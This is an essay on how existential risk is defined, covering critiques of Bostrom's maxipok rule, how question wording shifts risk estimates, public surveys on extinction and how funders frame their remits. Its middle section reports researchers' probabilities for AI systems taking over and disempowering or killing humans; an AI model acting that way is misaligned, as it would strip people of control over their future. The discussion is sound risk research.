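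### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Futures could also form two clusters without convergence or a limit on value if one use of resources produces far more value than nearly anything else. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that set out to make valorium would have an enormously good future, and almost any other civilisation would produce almost no value by comparison.

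Their precise version of the claim, "Extremity of the Best", is about likely uses of resources. Roughly, the claim is that uses which do some good but fall well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth of the best uses' value per unit of resources.

Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that possible futures fall into two groups. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are also not working cars, yet General Motors makes working cars. The answer depends on how future people are likely to use resources, and some of them will probably be trying to do good.

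If we assume that only pleasure and suffering matter, the evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation, and there is some evidence that pleasure works similarly.

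These findings are compatible. For example, holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even though holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also tests our intuitions with a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of your life. The gamble has a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall. If the best possible experience were more than 1,000 times as good as the best you have had, the gamble would have the higher expected value. MacAskill and Assadi think the guaranteed ten years are intuitively better, or at least that the answer is unclear.

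That is weak evidence, because we may be unable to imagine such experiences. Humans also evolved under more pressure to feel intense pain than intense joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds with a different origin might be capable of much more intense joy. If things other than pleasure matter, the question is even harder, because nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is 1,000 times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

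Most futures could also be nearly worthless because a good future has to get many things right at once. Shulman argues in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* that if a future's value is the product of many factors, fixing one leaves most of the others unfixed. If ten factors each halve the value, the future is worth about 0.1% of the best possible one. Fixing one factor raises this to about 0.2%, which leaves the future in the bottom cluster. Although this gain is tiny compared with the best possible future, it doubles the value of the future we expect, whereas eliminating a 10% risk of extinction would increase expected value by only about 11%.

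### Dividing the future between groups

MacAskill and Assadi have an objection to Dichotomy that applies even if valorium is 1,000 times better than anything else. Different groups may control different parts of space. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its star systems against a much stronger attacker, for example by surrounding them with dust or threatening to destroy the resources the attacker wants. If so, the original division of space could last indefinitely.

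If the groups making valorium hold 30% of all resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. With other shares it could be worth 5% or 80%, so futures can fall anywhere between worthless and the best possible. The same could happen if one person split their resources between valorium and something much less valuable.

We may be able to influence these shares before space settlement begins. In the example, raising the valorium makers' share from 30% to 31% would add about 1 to the expected value of the future, while removing a 1% risk of extinction would add only 0.3. The change in share would do more good, even though it is far too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

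If value has an upper limit, even a small share of resources might be enough to bring the future close to that limit. But this works only if the other groups don't use their resources to produce suffering or other bad things.

A commenter who said they were confused by this objection thought that division might support Dichotomy. With a vast number of groups, good and bad territories would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value. If 1,000 equal territories each had an independent 50% chance of being worth 100 and were otherwise worth nothing, their average value would nearly always be between 45 and 55. Extinction would be worth 0, so futures would fall into two distinct clusters.

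But Dichotomy also requires that we can't move the clusters. If better institutions raised each territory's chance of going well from 50% to 60%, the upper cluster would move from about 50 to about 60. The commenter expected the average to be hard to influence, and it might be if there were many unrelated territories. But the territories may be related. If they were all settled from Earth with similar laws or AI systems, one early decision could affect them all. Their values would also rise and fall together, which would make the average much less predictable.

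Another commenter expected near-optimal results from the resources people use according to a thorough process of moral reflection, and almost no value from the rest. The future as a whole could then have any value between these extremes, depending on the share of resources used that way.

### Uncertainty about the theories

We don't know whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you give a 50% chance to a theory on which the future will be worth either almost nothing or almost 100, and a 50% chance to a theory on which all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Overall, there is then a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 10 and 90, so your forecast doesn't divide futures into just two groups.

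MacAskill and Assadi consider a possible reply: if much more is at stake when futures form two clusters, we should perhaps act as if they do, even if we think it unlikely. For example, someone might think that societies will converge on the best future only if there are objective moral truths, and that how we use the cosmos matters much less if there aren't any. They answer that objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, since powerful people could ignore them.

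The reply has more force for Extremity of the Best. Comparing the stakes on different moral theories requires a common unit. One method is to assume that some small event, such as stubbing your toe, is equally important on all the theories. Theories on which the best futures are enormously better than ordinary life then have much higher stakes.

But more extreme theories would have even higher stakes. Suppose we give an 89% chance to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, 10% to a theory on which they are 1,000 times as good, and 1% to a theory on which they are 100,000 times as good. On average, the best uses are then about 1,100 times as good, and the theory with a 1% chance contributes 1,000 of this. A theory on which they are ten billion times as good would add about a million to this average even if it had only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

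The average depends almost entirely on the most extreme theory we include, and it may have no finite value. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to extreme claims. Other methods, such as assuming that all theories assign the same value to their best possible outcomes, don't favour Extremity of the Best in this way. Even if the reply succeeded, it wouldn't answer the objection about divided resources.

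### The world government

If Dichotomy is false, maxipok can recommend the worse of two options. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with the strong world government already mentioned. In their example, advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can prevent this by forming a strong world government, but doing so would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

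| | Chance of extinction this century | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 0% | 95 | 95 |

The world government reduces expected value from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4%. A 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't count under maxipok, which therefore favours the world government.

The example depends on the loss being permanent and the danger temporary. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk every century, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without a world government. Nearly all of the future's value comes after that, so the world government would be the better choice. It would also be better if the risk this century were above 5%.

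The example also shows how narrow the clusters have to be for maxipok to work. A future worth 95 and a future worth 100 could easily belong to the same cluster of very good futures. But if our best efforts can change the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point, the five-point difference between those futures matters more than that change. MacAskill and Assadi say that maxipok follows from Dichotomy if we also assume that we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They regard these assumptions as fairly innocuous, but the second is stronger than it sounds, because the differences must be small even compared with the gap multiplied by the change in probability that we can achieve.

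### Whether a rule of thumb can be false

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects to calling maxipok false. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and no rule of thumb is always right, so we should ask how often maxipok gives good answers and whether people would do better with a different rule. On this view, the world government is one case in which maxipok fails, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

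Cotton-Barratt thinks the real target is "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt the maxipok rule. Unlike a rule of thumb, this claim can be false. He has disputed it himself, arguing that other rules might be more effective, while roughly accepting Dichotomy.

MacAskill and Assadi say they are replacing Bostrom's maxipok rule with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible impact through reducing existential risk. A single high-stakes exception would refute this claim. Cotton-Barratt replies that he might not have accepted such a strong claim even when he generally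 believed in maxipok. To give up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that some exist.

This is a fair criticism of the argument from the world government, but Bostrom sometimes made stronger claims. In a 2003 paper that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and a reader who takes that literally will not look for exceptions.

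Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, which he finds much more plausible. It concerns things that could become locked in, have predictable long-term effects on the total value of the future, and move us away from the best outcomes. He thinks that most of these would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would be without any such lock-in, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves.

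This could still leave maxipok useful as a rule of thumb. Suppose there are ten equally likely harmful lock-ins. Nine would reduce the value of the future from 100 to 5, and the tenth would reduce it to 70. The nine account for 97% of the expected loss, so someone who worked only on existential catastrophes would miss very little. The tenth would deserve priority only if it were more than about three times as easy to prevent as each of the others.

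The weaker form also changes how we classify much of the work MacAskill and Assadi recommend. They present digital rights and the allocation of space resources as ways to improve the future other than reducing existential risk. If getting digital rights wrong would permanently reduce the future's value by 95%, preventing that mistake is existential risk reduction, and maxipok supports it.

Whether the weaker form is true depends partly on Extremity of the Best. If the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than most others, locking in the wrong values could easily destroy over 90% of the future's value. If they are only twice as good, it would destroy about half. Cotton-Barratt accepts exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't. The weaker form also covers only lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes, so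 it has little bearing on making a good lock-in better.

### Agreement

A commenter defended maxipok as easier for countries to coordinate around, because it doesn't seem to commit them to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worried that abandoning maxipok would encourage people to impose their own choices on everyone else.

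This is a good reason to work together on preventing extinction, but maxipok is about existential catastrophe in the broad sense. The same three governments might disagree about whether a permanent world government or a comfortable plateau would be a catastrophe. They could also agree to leave some questions open, which doesn't require agreeing on what the best future looks like. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

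### From existential catastrophes to grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who want to improve the long-term future should work on grand challenges, where our decisions change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. Besides digital rights and space, *Against Maxipok* mentions the design of the first global governing institutions and whether powerful countries remain democratic while AI advances rapidly. Events that look temporary can qualify too. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then AI could make the regime permanent.

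The new category of grand challenges has a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe, 0.1% rather than 50% or 90%. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of the future's value if it happened, whereas a grand challenge is defined by how much our decisions change expected value, which depends on how likely the event is and how much we can do about it.

A threat can therefore be an existential risk without being a grand challenge. Matheny's asteroid deflection system might remove a one in two million risk of extinction, which would raise expected value by about 0.00005%, far below the 0.1% threshold. The decision about the world government changes expected value by about 4%, so it is a grand challenge.

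The 0.1% threshold is just as arbitrary as the others, but its exact value matters less. Lowering it to 0.05% would give us more decisions to investigate, but we could still rank them by expected value. By contrast, moving the threshold for existential catastrophe can change which action maxipok recommends.

The 0.1% threshold could still mislead people who used it to decide what is worth doing. It doesn't account for cost, so a cheap improvement of 0.05% might be a better use of money than an expensive one of 0.2%. Whether something meets the threshold also depends on how we group decisions. Ten space treaties might each change expected value by 0.03% and fail to qualify, while "space governance" as a whole would qualify with 0.3%.

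In a later forum comment, MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He accepts that the second figure would be lower if it included only events whose effects we could predict.

Prediction is difficult for existential risk too. A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that we don't even know whether to slow AI development or to press on in the hope of solving alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. But grand challenges can require finer judgements. We need only a rough idea of how bad a permanent tyranny would be to know that it would be an existential catastrophe. If we can't tell whether the strong world government would make the future 5% worse or 0.5% worse, however, we don't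 know whether to support it.

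## How wording changes risk estimates and public judgements

In the invented example with six futures, existential risk ranged from 2% to 60% depending on the definition. Real estimates also depend on the definition. This is clearest when one person answers several versions of the question, because their evidence and general outlook stay the same.

### One person, several estimates

In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several bad outcomes, after people misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

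| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| AI takes over, including AI that other AI systems built | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Someone who asked Christiano for "the risk from AI" could get any of these answers. He thinks that if AI took over, there would be a 50% chance that most people survive, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little.

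Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying for another reason, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. Of the five figures, it is the closest to an estimate of existential risk, but it differs because Christiano counts every takeover, although he says a takeover might not be objectively terrible, and sets no threshold for how much value humanity has to lose.

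One reader put the chance of an irreversibly worse future at 80–90% and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing that it was 46%, the reader said their views were closer than they had seemed. They still disagreed, but part of the apparent gap had come from comparing answers to different questions.

Another participant in the discussion gave 24% to takeover and 31% to "doom", which also included catastrophic misuse of AI. They thought many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at only 15–20%. They also gave 33% to outcomes that fit none of their categories, which a survey with a single yes-or-no outcome could not record.

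A risk estimate can depend as much on the assumptions in the question as on the outcome it asks about. Christiano's 15% estimate takes into account the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover. He would put it at about 50% if nobody made any effort. He called the meaning of "no intervention" seriously ambiguous, because it is hard to separate regulation from the precautions companies would take anyway.

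Estimates also depend on which causes the question covers. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If we add the two, this person's estimate for AI in general is roughly four times their estimate for misaligned AI alone.

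Christiano warned that all his figures were rough and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, so the difference between 20% and 22% isn't meaningful. The gap between 11% and 46% reflects more than this imprecision, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one and must be at least as likely. But the distinction had little effect on what he chose to work on. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10% or 90%, but he expected that a world run by AI systems that didn't care much about people would be bad for them either way.

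### Surveys of specialists

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on AI risk about futures whose value would be "drastically less" than it could have been. He had considered writing "existential risk" instead, but worried that some people would take this to mean extinction and others the loss of everything humanity could achieve in space.

His wording avoided that confusion, but people could still disagree about "drastically". In the discussion of the results, Bensinger thought losing 10% of our potential would count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's original definition, and losing 0.1% wouldn't quite. One participant would have preferred a stated percentage. The choice of threshold can matter a lot, since lowering it from nine-tenths of the best possible value to half tripled the risk in the six-futures example.

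The best-known survey question for AI researchers describes the outcome without mentioning value. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

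This outcome is broader than extinction but not the same as existential catastrophe. It includes an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless, even if the AI then creates an excellent future. It is less clear whether a permanent human dictatorship counts, because most people would lose their power but some would keep theirs. A comfortable world that never developed further wouldn't count. An AI researcher who was very worried about dictatorship could therefore answer 5% and still think existential risk from AI was much higher.

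Kestin and Soares reused the question in March 2026, before and after a public event at Harvard. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose answers were matched across both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

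The wording was the same both times, so it can't explain the increase. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The arguments may have changed some people's minds, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher risk.

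Wording could explain part of the gap between this audience's initial median of around 50% and the researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", while Grace and colleagues did not. Christiano's estimate more than tripled under a similar but stronger assumption. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, picked from seven ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. We can't tell from the two results how much each difference contributed to the gap.

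Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The proportion who agreed rose from 93% to 96%. In their abstract, they call this agreement about "AI existential risk", the term they also use for the question about extinction or disempowerment. The statement mentions only extinction, so someone who expected AI to disempower people without killing them could give a high answer to the earlier question and still reject the statement.

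Answers can also differ when the wording is identical. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in July 2023, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

Vague wording can also affect how readers interpret an expert's estimate. One commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an early version of Carlsmith's report, recalled that in 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence at 1–10% over the next hundred years. That phrase could include catastrophes that humanity recovers from, so the risk of an existential catastrophe alone should be lower. Yet the commenter believed, from private correspondence, that over 80% of specialists put the existential risk alone above 10%. The commenter also said that Christiano's first draft of a 2019 essay had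 led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

In another online exchange, someone asked a sceptic why they seemed to give only about a one in a million chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans by 2032. The sceptic might have expected advanced AI to arrive later, or might have thought that a takeover would leave some survivors. The questioner thought that a takeover could well kill billions but probably not everyone, and preferred to ask about "violent misaligned AI takeover". Someone could think extinction very unlikely and still be very worried about such a takeover.

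### How likely the public thinks extinction is

Surveys of the public often have "existential risk" in the title but cover only extinction in their questions. Rethink Priorities (2024), for example, surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain about existential risks by asking them to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Respondents who most feared a permanent dictatorship had no reason to list it unless they also expected it to kill everyone.

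*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a test of whether wording affects risk estimates. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked one group of Americans how likely humans were to "go extinct" and another how likely they were to "be wiped out", with 395 respondents in total. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Across both groups, the median estimates were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500.

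Only "wiped out" suggests violence, but both phrases mean that no humans are left. We therefore can't infer from the result whether people would give higher estimates for a permanent loss of most of the future's value.

How people record their answers seems to matter more than the choice between those two phrases. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys about extinction in the next 50 years, offering 18 answers, six of them below 1%. In two samples of over 200 people, the same question produced medians of 1% and 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. The lowest option in a 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". In their sample of 2,073 people in four countries, 24% put the risk over the next hundred years at 50% or more. In the 2018 survey, where people typed a number, 13% did.

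Asking people to type a number can also produce misleading estimates. In the 2018 survey, 34% of people entered zero for the risk of human extinction in the next 50 years and only 5% entered something between zero and 1%, so some of the zeros were probably rounded. One commenter suggested that a person who roughly agreed with experts that something had a one in a million chance might enter 1%, because it felt like the bottom of the scale, and then report being very confident. Many people reported complete confidence, although 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

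We therefore can't measure the effect of a definition by comparing a poll about extinction with a separate poll about existential catastrophe. A better test would randomly assign people to one of three questions, with the same time limit and answer format: (1) human extinction, (2) extinction or permanent disempowerment, or (3) the permanent loss of most of the future's value. Each person could then answer the other two. The first answers would show how the wording affects otherwise similar groups, and the later ones would show whether people recognise that the broader outcomes must be at least as likely as extinction. Researchers have rarely run such a test. Christiano's list lets us compare one person's estimates across definitions, but he is unusually well informed.

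### How bad the public thinks extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports experiments on how bad people think extinction would be, with participants randomly assigned to different wordings. The experiments adapted Parfit's comparison between peace and two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

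Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other groups saw modified versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, utopian version, survivors eventually enjoyed a very long future that was "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows, for each group, what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

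| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Among the British and American public, the increases over the original version were all statistically significant, except for sterilisation in the American sample.

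Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, at least when they read the plain version. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the immediate victims and neglecting the long-term future. If only the deaths matter, killing 80% of people is four-fifths as bad as killing everyone. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken the focus on victims, and the reminder drew attention to the future.

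But the original version leaves open whether the survivors of the 80% catastrophe recover. Suppose a future with no catastrophe or with a full recovery is worth 100, and extinction or a failure to recover is worth 0. If recovery has a 90% chance, the catastrophe lowers the expected value by 10, and killing the survivors lowers it by another 90. If recovery has only a 30% chance, the losses are 70 and 30. Someone who cared only about the long-term future could therefore judge either difference to be the greater one, depending on how likely they thought recovery was.

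The other versions are also harder to interpret because they differ in how likely recovery seems. Sterilising 80% of people would leave cities, farms and knowledge intact, so recovery might seem more likely than after 80% had died. Participants given the long-term reminder read that recovery is possible, while those given the utopian version read that it happens and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. The rise from 50% to 77% in the British sample could come from the promise of a better future, as Schubert and colleagues think, or partly from the guaranteed recovery and the extra detail about what extinction would destroy.

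Their first study gives separate evidence that the quality of the future matters. Of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present if humanity survived. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), which fits an expected-value view of extinction.

People can think extinction is bad without thinking it is uniquely bad. In the same study, people felt strongly that we should prevent it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority and thought it deserves far more resources.

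It isn't clear which answers best reflect what people believe. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), an article about the experiments, suggests that small differences in wording may change people's views on the badness of extinction unusually easily, because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They take this as a hint that more people would agree with Parfit after careful thought.

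None of the versions included a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse. If the second outcome had been "a regime that keeps everyone in misery until humanity dies out", the answers would have shown whether the public groups such futures with extinction, as Bostrom's definition does. Many people think a recoverable disaster is nearly as bad as extinction, but we can't infer much from that about how they view disasters that humanity survives but cannot recover from.

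### What people take "existential" to mean

Politicians and journalists often call climate change an "existential threat". CSER's *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an ‘existential threat’?* contrasts this with researchers' use of the phrase for something that ends human life, not just life as we know it. But Beard, whom the article quotes, calls human extinction only the "archetype" of an existential risk, which leaves room for other kinds.

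People's intuitive idea of an existential catastrophe may not match Bostrom's definition, even when it includes more than extinction. One online commenter would have counted the collapse of society, but probably not a future in which humanity can never leave the solar system. Bostrom's definition excludes a collapse from which humanity recovers, but plausibly includes permanent confinement to the solar system. The commenter thought the technical meaning would tend to confuse people in wider discussion.

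In "The ordinary meaning of existential risk", Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter studied how people understand the term. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that Winter helped to run, was interested in how people's understanding and use of the term might inform lawmakers. If a law required an agency to reduce "existential risk" without defining it, and a court relied on the ordinary meaning, that meaning could determine whether the agency's duties included preventing a permanent dictatorship.

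Researchers also use "existential risk" narrowly when it suits their purpose. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of how humanity might die out, gives Bostrom's broad definition but considers only the scenarios related to extinction, and so treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studied how people allocate resources to give humanity the best chance of surviving several risks, and introduced the term with only the extinction part of Bostrom's definition. This keeps the task simple. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, independent threat, it has a 45% chance of surviving both. With the full definition, participants would also have had to decide which futures count as failures even though humanity survives.

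The term "existential risk" may put people off for reasons unrelated to its definition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and the existential-risk theme performed worst. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and cannot relate extinction to their own lives. Broad definitions of existential risk also cover permanent dictatorship, and a message about living under one would be less about death and easier for people to relate to their own lives.

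## The definitions in funding and public argument

Organisations that fund work on existential risk rarely use that term to define the scope of their funding. Most use broader or vaguer terms, so applicants don't have to show that the outcome they hope to prevent would destroy a particular share of the future's value, such as half or nine-tenths.

### How funders describe their aims

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, defines a global catastrophic risk on its fund page *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* as one that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale". Its example is a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Humanity could recover from such a pandemic within decades, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship would also meet the fund's definition, because it would severely harm nearly everyone. A comfortable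 world whose technology never advances fits less easily, because nobody in it is obviously harmed, although Bostrom classes it as permanent stagnation.

Most of Coefficient Giving's work on these risks belongs to separate funds for AI and biosecurity. According to *Navigating Transformative AI*, the AI fund aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and to help society prepare for major advances in AI. The second aim could cover work that improves futures in which we survive. But the fund mostly lists safety research, governance and training more people to work on both, all of which could serve either aim.

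Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, promises "bold philanthropy for a flourishing future" but describes its work as reducing risks from advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. It also funds some work outside that description. Its *Request for Proposals*, issued with two other funders, invites projects on whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. This work might prevent a great deal of suffering without making extinction less likely. Whether it also reduces existential risk depends on how much of the future's value we would lose by treating digital minds badly.

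The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, has the broadest aim of these funders, the "long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". It expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, about half of it through a main track open to any project that serves this aim. It set aside $2–4 million each for a "freedom" track, on preventing tyranny and concentrations of authority, and a "fairness" track, on using AI to empower the disempowered. Three further rounds of the same size cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Someone who wants to make surviving futures freer or fairer can therefore apply for money reserved for that purpose without having to show that their project is better than one that prevents extinction.

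The self-enhancement round has a narrower focus. Its organisers warn that AI "could entirely replace the human species, and we don't want that". Although their mission refers to all sentient life, they don't ask whether the AI systems that replaced humans would be sentient or flourish. For this round, at least, they treat human extinction as bad whatever comes afterwards.

The Long-Term Future Fund combined the two kinds of option differently. In 2020 it aimed to influence "the long-term trajectory of civilization" through grants that address global catastrophic risks. This matches the broad sense of "trajectory change" used by Beckstead, who was then an adviser to the fund. In early 2025 the fund invited applications from people helping humanity to navigate existential risks or improving its long-term flourishing, which presents the two as alternatives. The new wording doesn't seem to reflect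 a change in what the fund supported. *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's 2026 shutdown announcement, describes its remit as broadly longtermist but its grants in recent years as mostly about AI risk.

Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 with about $1 million. It gives priority to reducing global catastrophic risks from AI. It will also consider "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, but expects these to be a small minority of its grants. For now it won't support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless the work also concerns AI, because it sees fewer opportunities there and has limited expertise. The fund's scope therefore depends more on the technology involved than on how bad the outcome would be. For example, it could support a project on the welfare of AI systems, but not a project to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone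 if AI played no part.

### Whether the definitions have changed any grants

EA Funds says that recent discussions, including those highlighted in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate weeks, informed its openness to funding work on flourishing futures and digital sentience. This is evidence that public discussion of futures in which humanity survives can affect what a fund will consider. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the definitions, because the Forum has held several debate weeks and EA Funds doesn't single out the one about extinction.

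EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says the fund expects such grants to be rare because it anticipates fewer applications in these areas. It does not give as a reason that improving surviving futures matters less. If researchers choose their topics partly by guessing what funders want, the forecast could contribute to the shortage of applications.

Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, which describes the new fund to donors, makes a stronger case for the less common grants. It calls avoiding global-scale harm from AI "necessary but not sufficient" for the transition to go well, because the kind of world that results also matters. It lists a rapid concentration of power as a possible cause of such harm, so work to prevent an AI-assisted dictatorship can be funded under the fund's main purpose rather than from the small share left for flourishing futures.

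*Closing the LTFF* gives practical rather than philosophical reasons for replacing a "long-term future" fund with an AI fund. The managers had other work that they thought more valuable, and some of their favourite grants created legal risks for the organisation that hosted the fund. They also wanted the new team to earn its own reputation instead of inheriting theirs. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives similar reasons for closing Longview's public fund in 2026, after the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. Running the fund well took sustained attention, and Longview thought it was better at advising major donors.

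Spending totals are also of little help in working out how definitions affect funding. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million that year, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The AI total could include work to stop AI from killing everyone, to prevent a coup or to protect digital minds. To measure that effect, we would need the same evaluators to rank the same applications twice, using a different definition each time.

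In *Democratising Risk*, first published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp suggest that the outlook behind the broad definitions appeals to important funders. They point to writing by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and calculate that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it related to existential risk. People sympathetic to the outlook therefore controlled a lot of money, but it might still have gone to the same work under a narrower definition, because much of that work also reduces the risk of extinction.

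### Paying by the basis point

A definition could affect grants more directly if funders measured how much each grant reduced existential risk. The usual unit is the basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. A grant that lowers existential risk from 20% to 19.99% reduces it by one basis point. Dividing a grant's cost by the number of basis points gives a price that funders can compare across projects.

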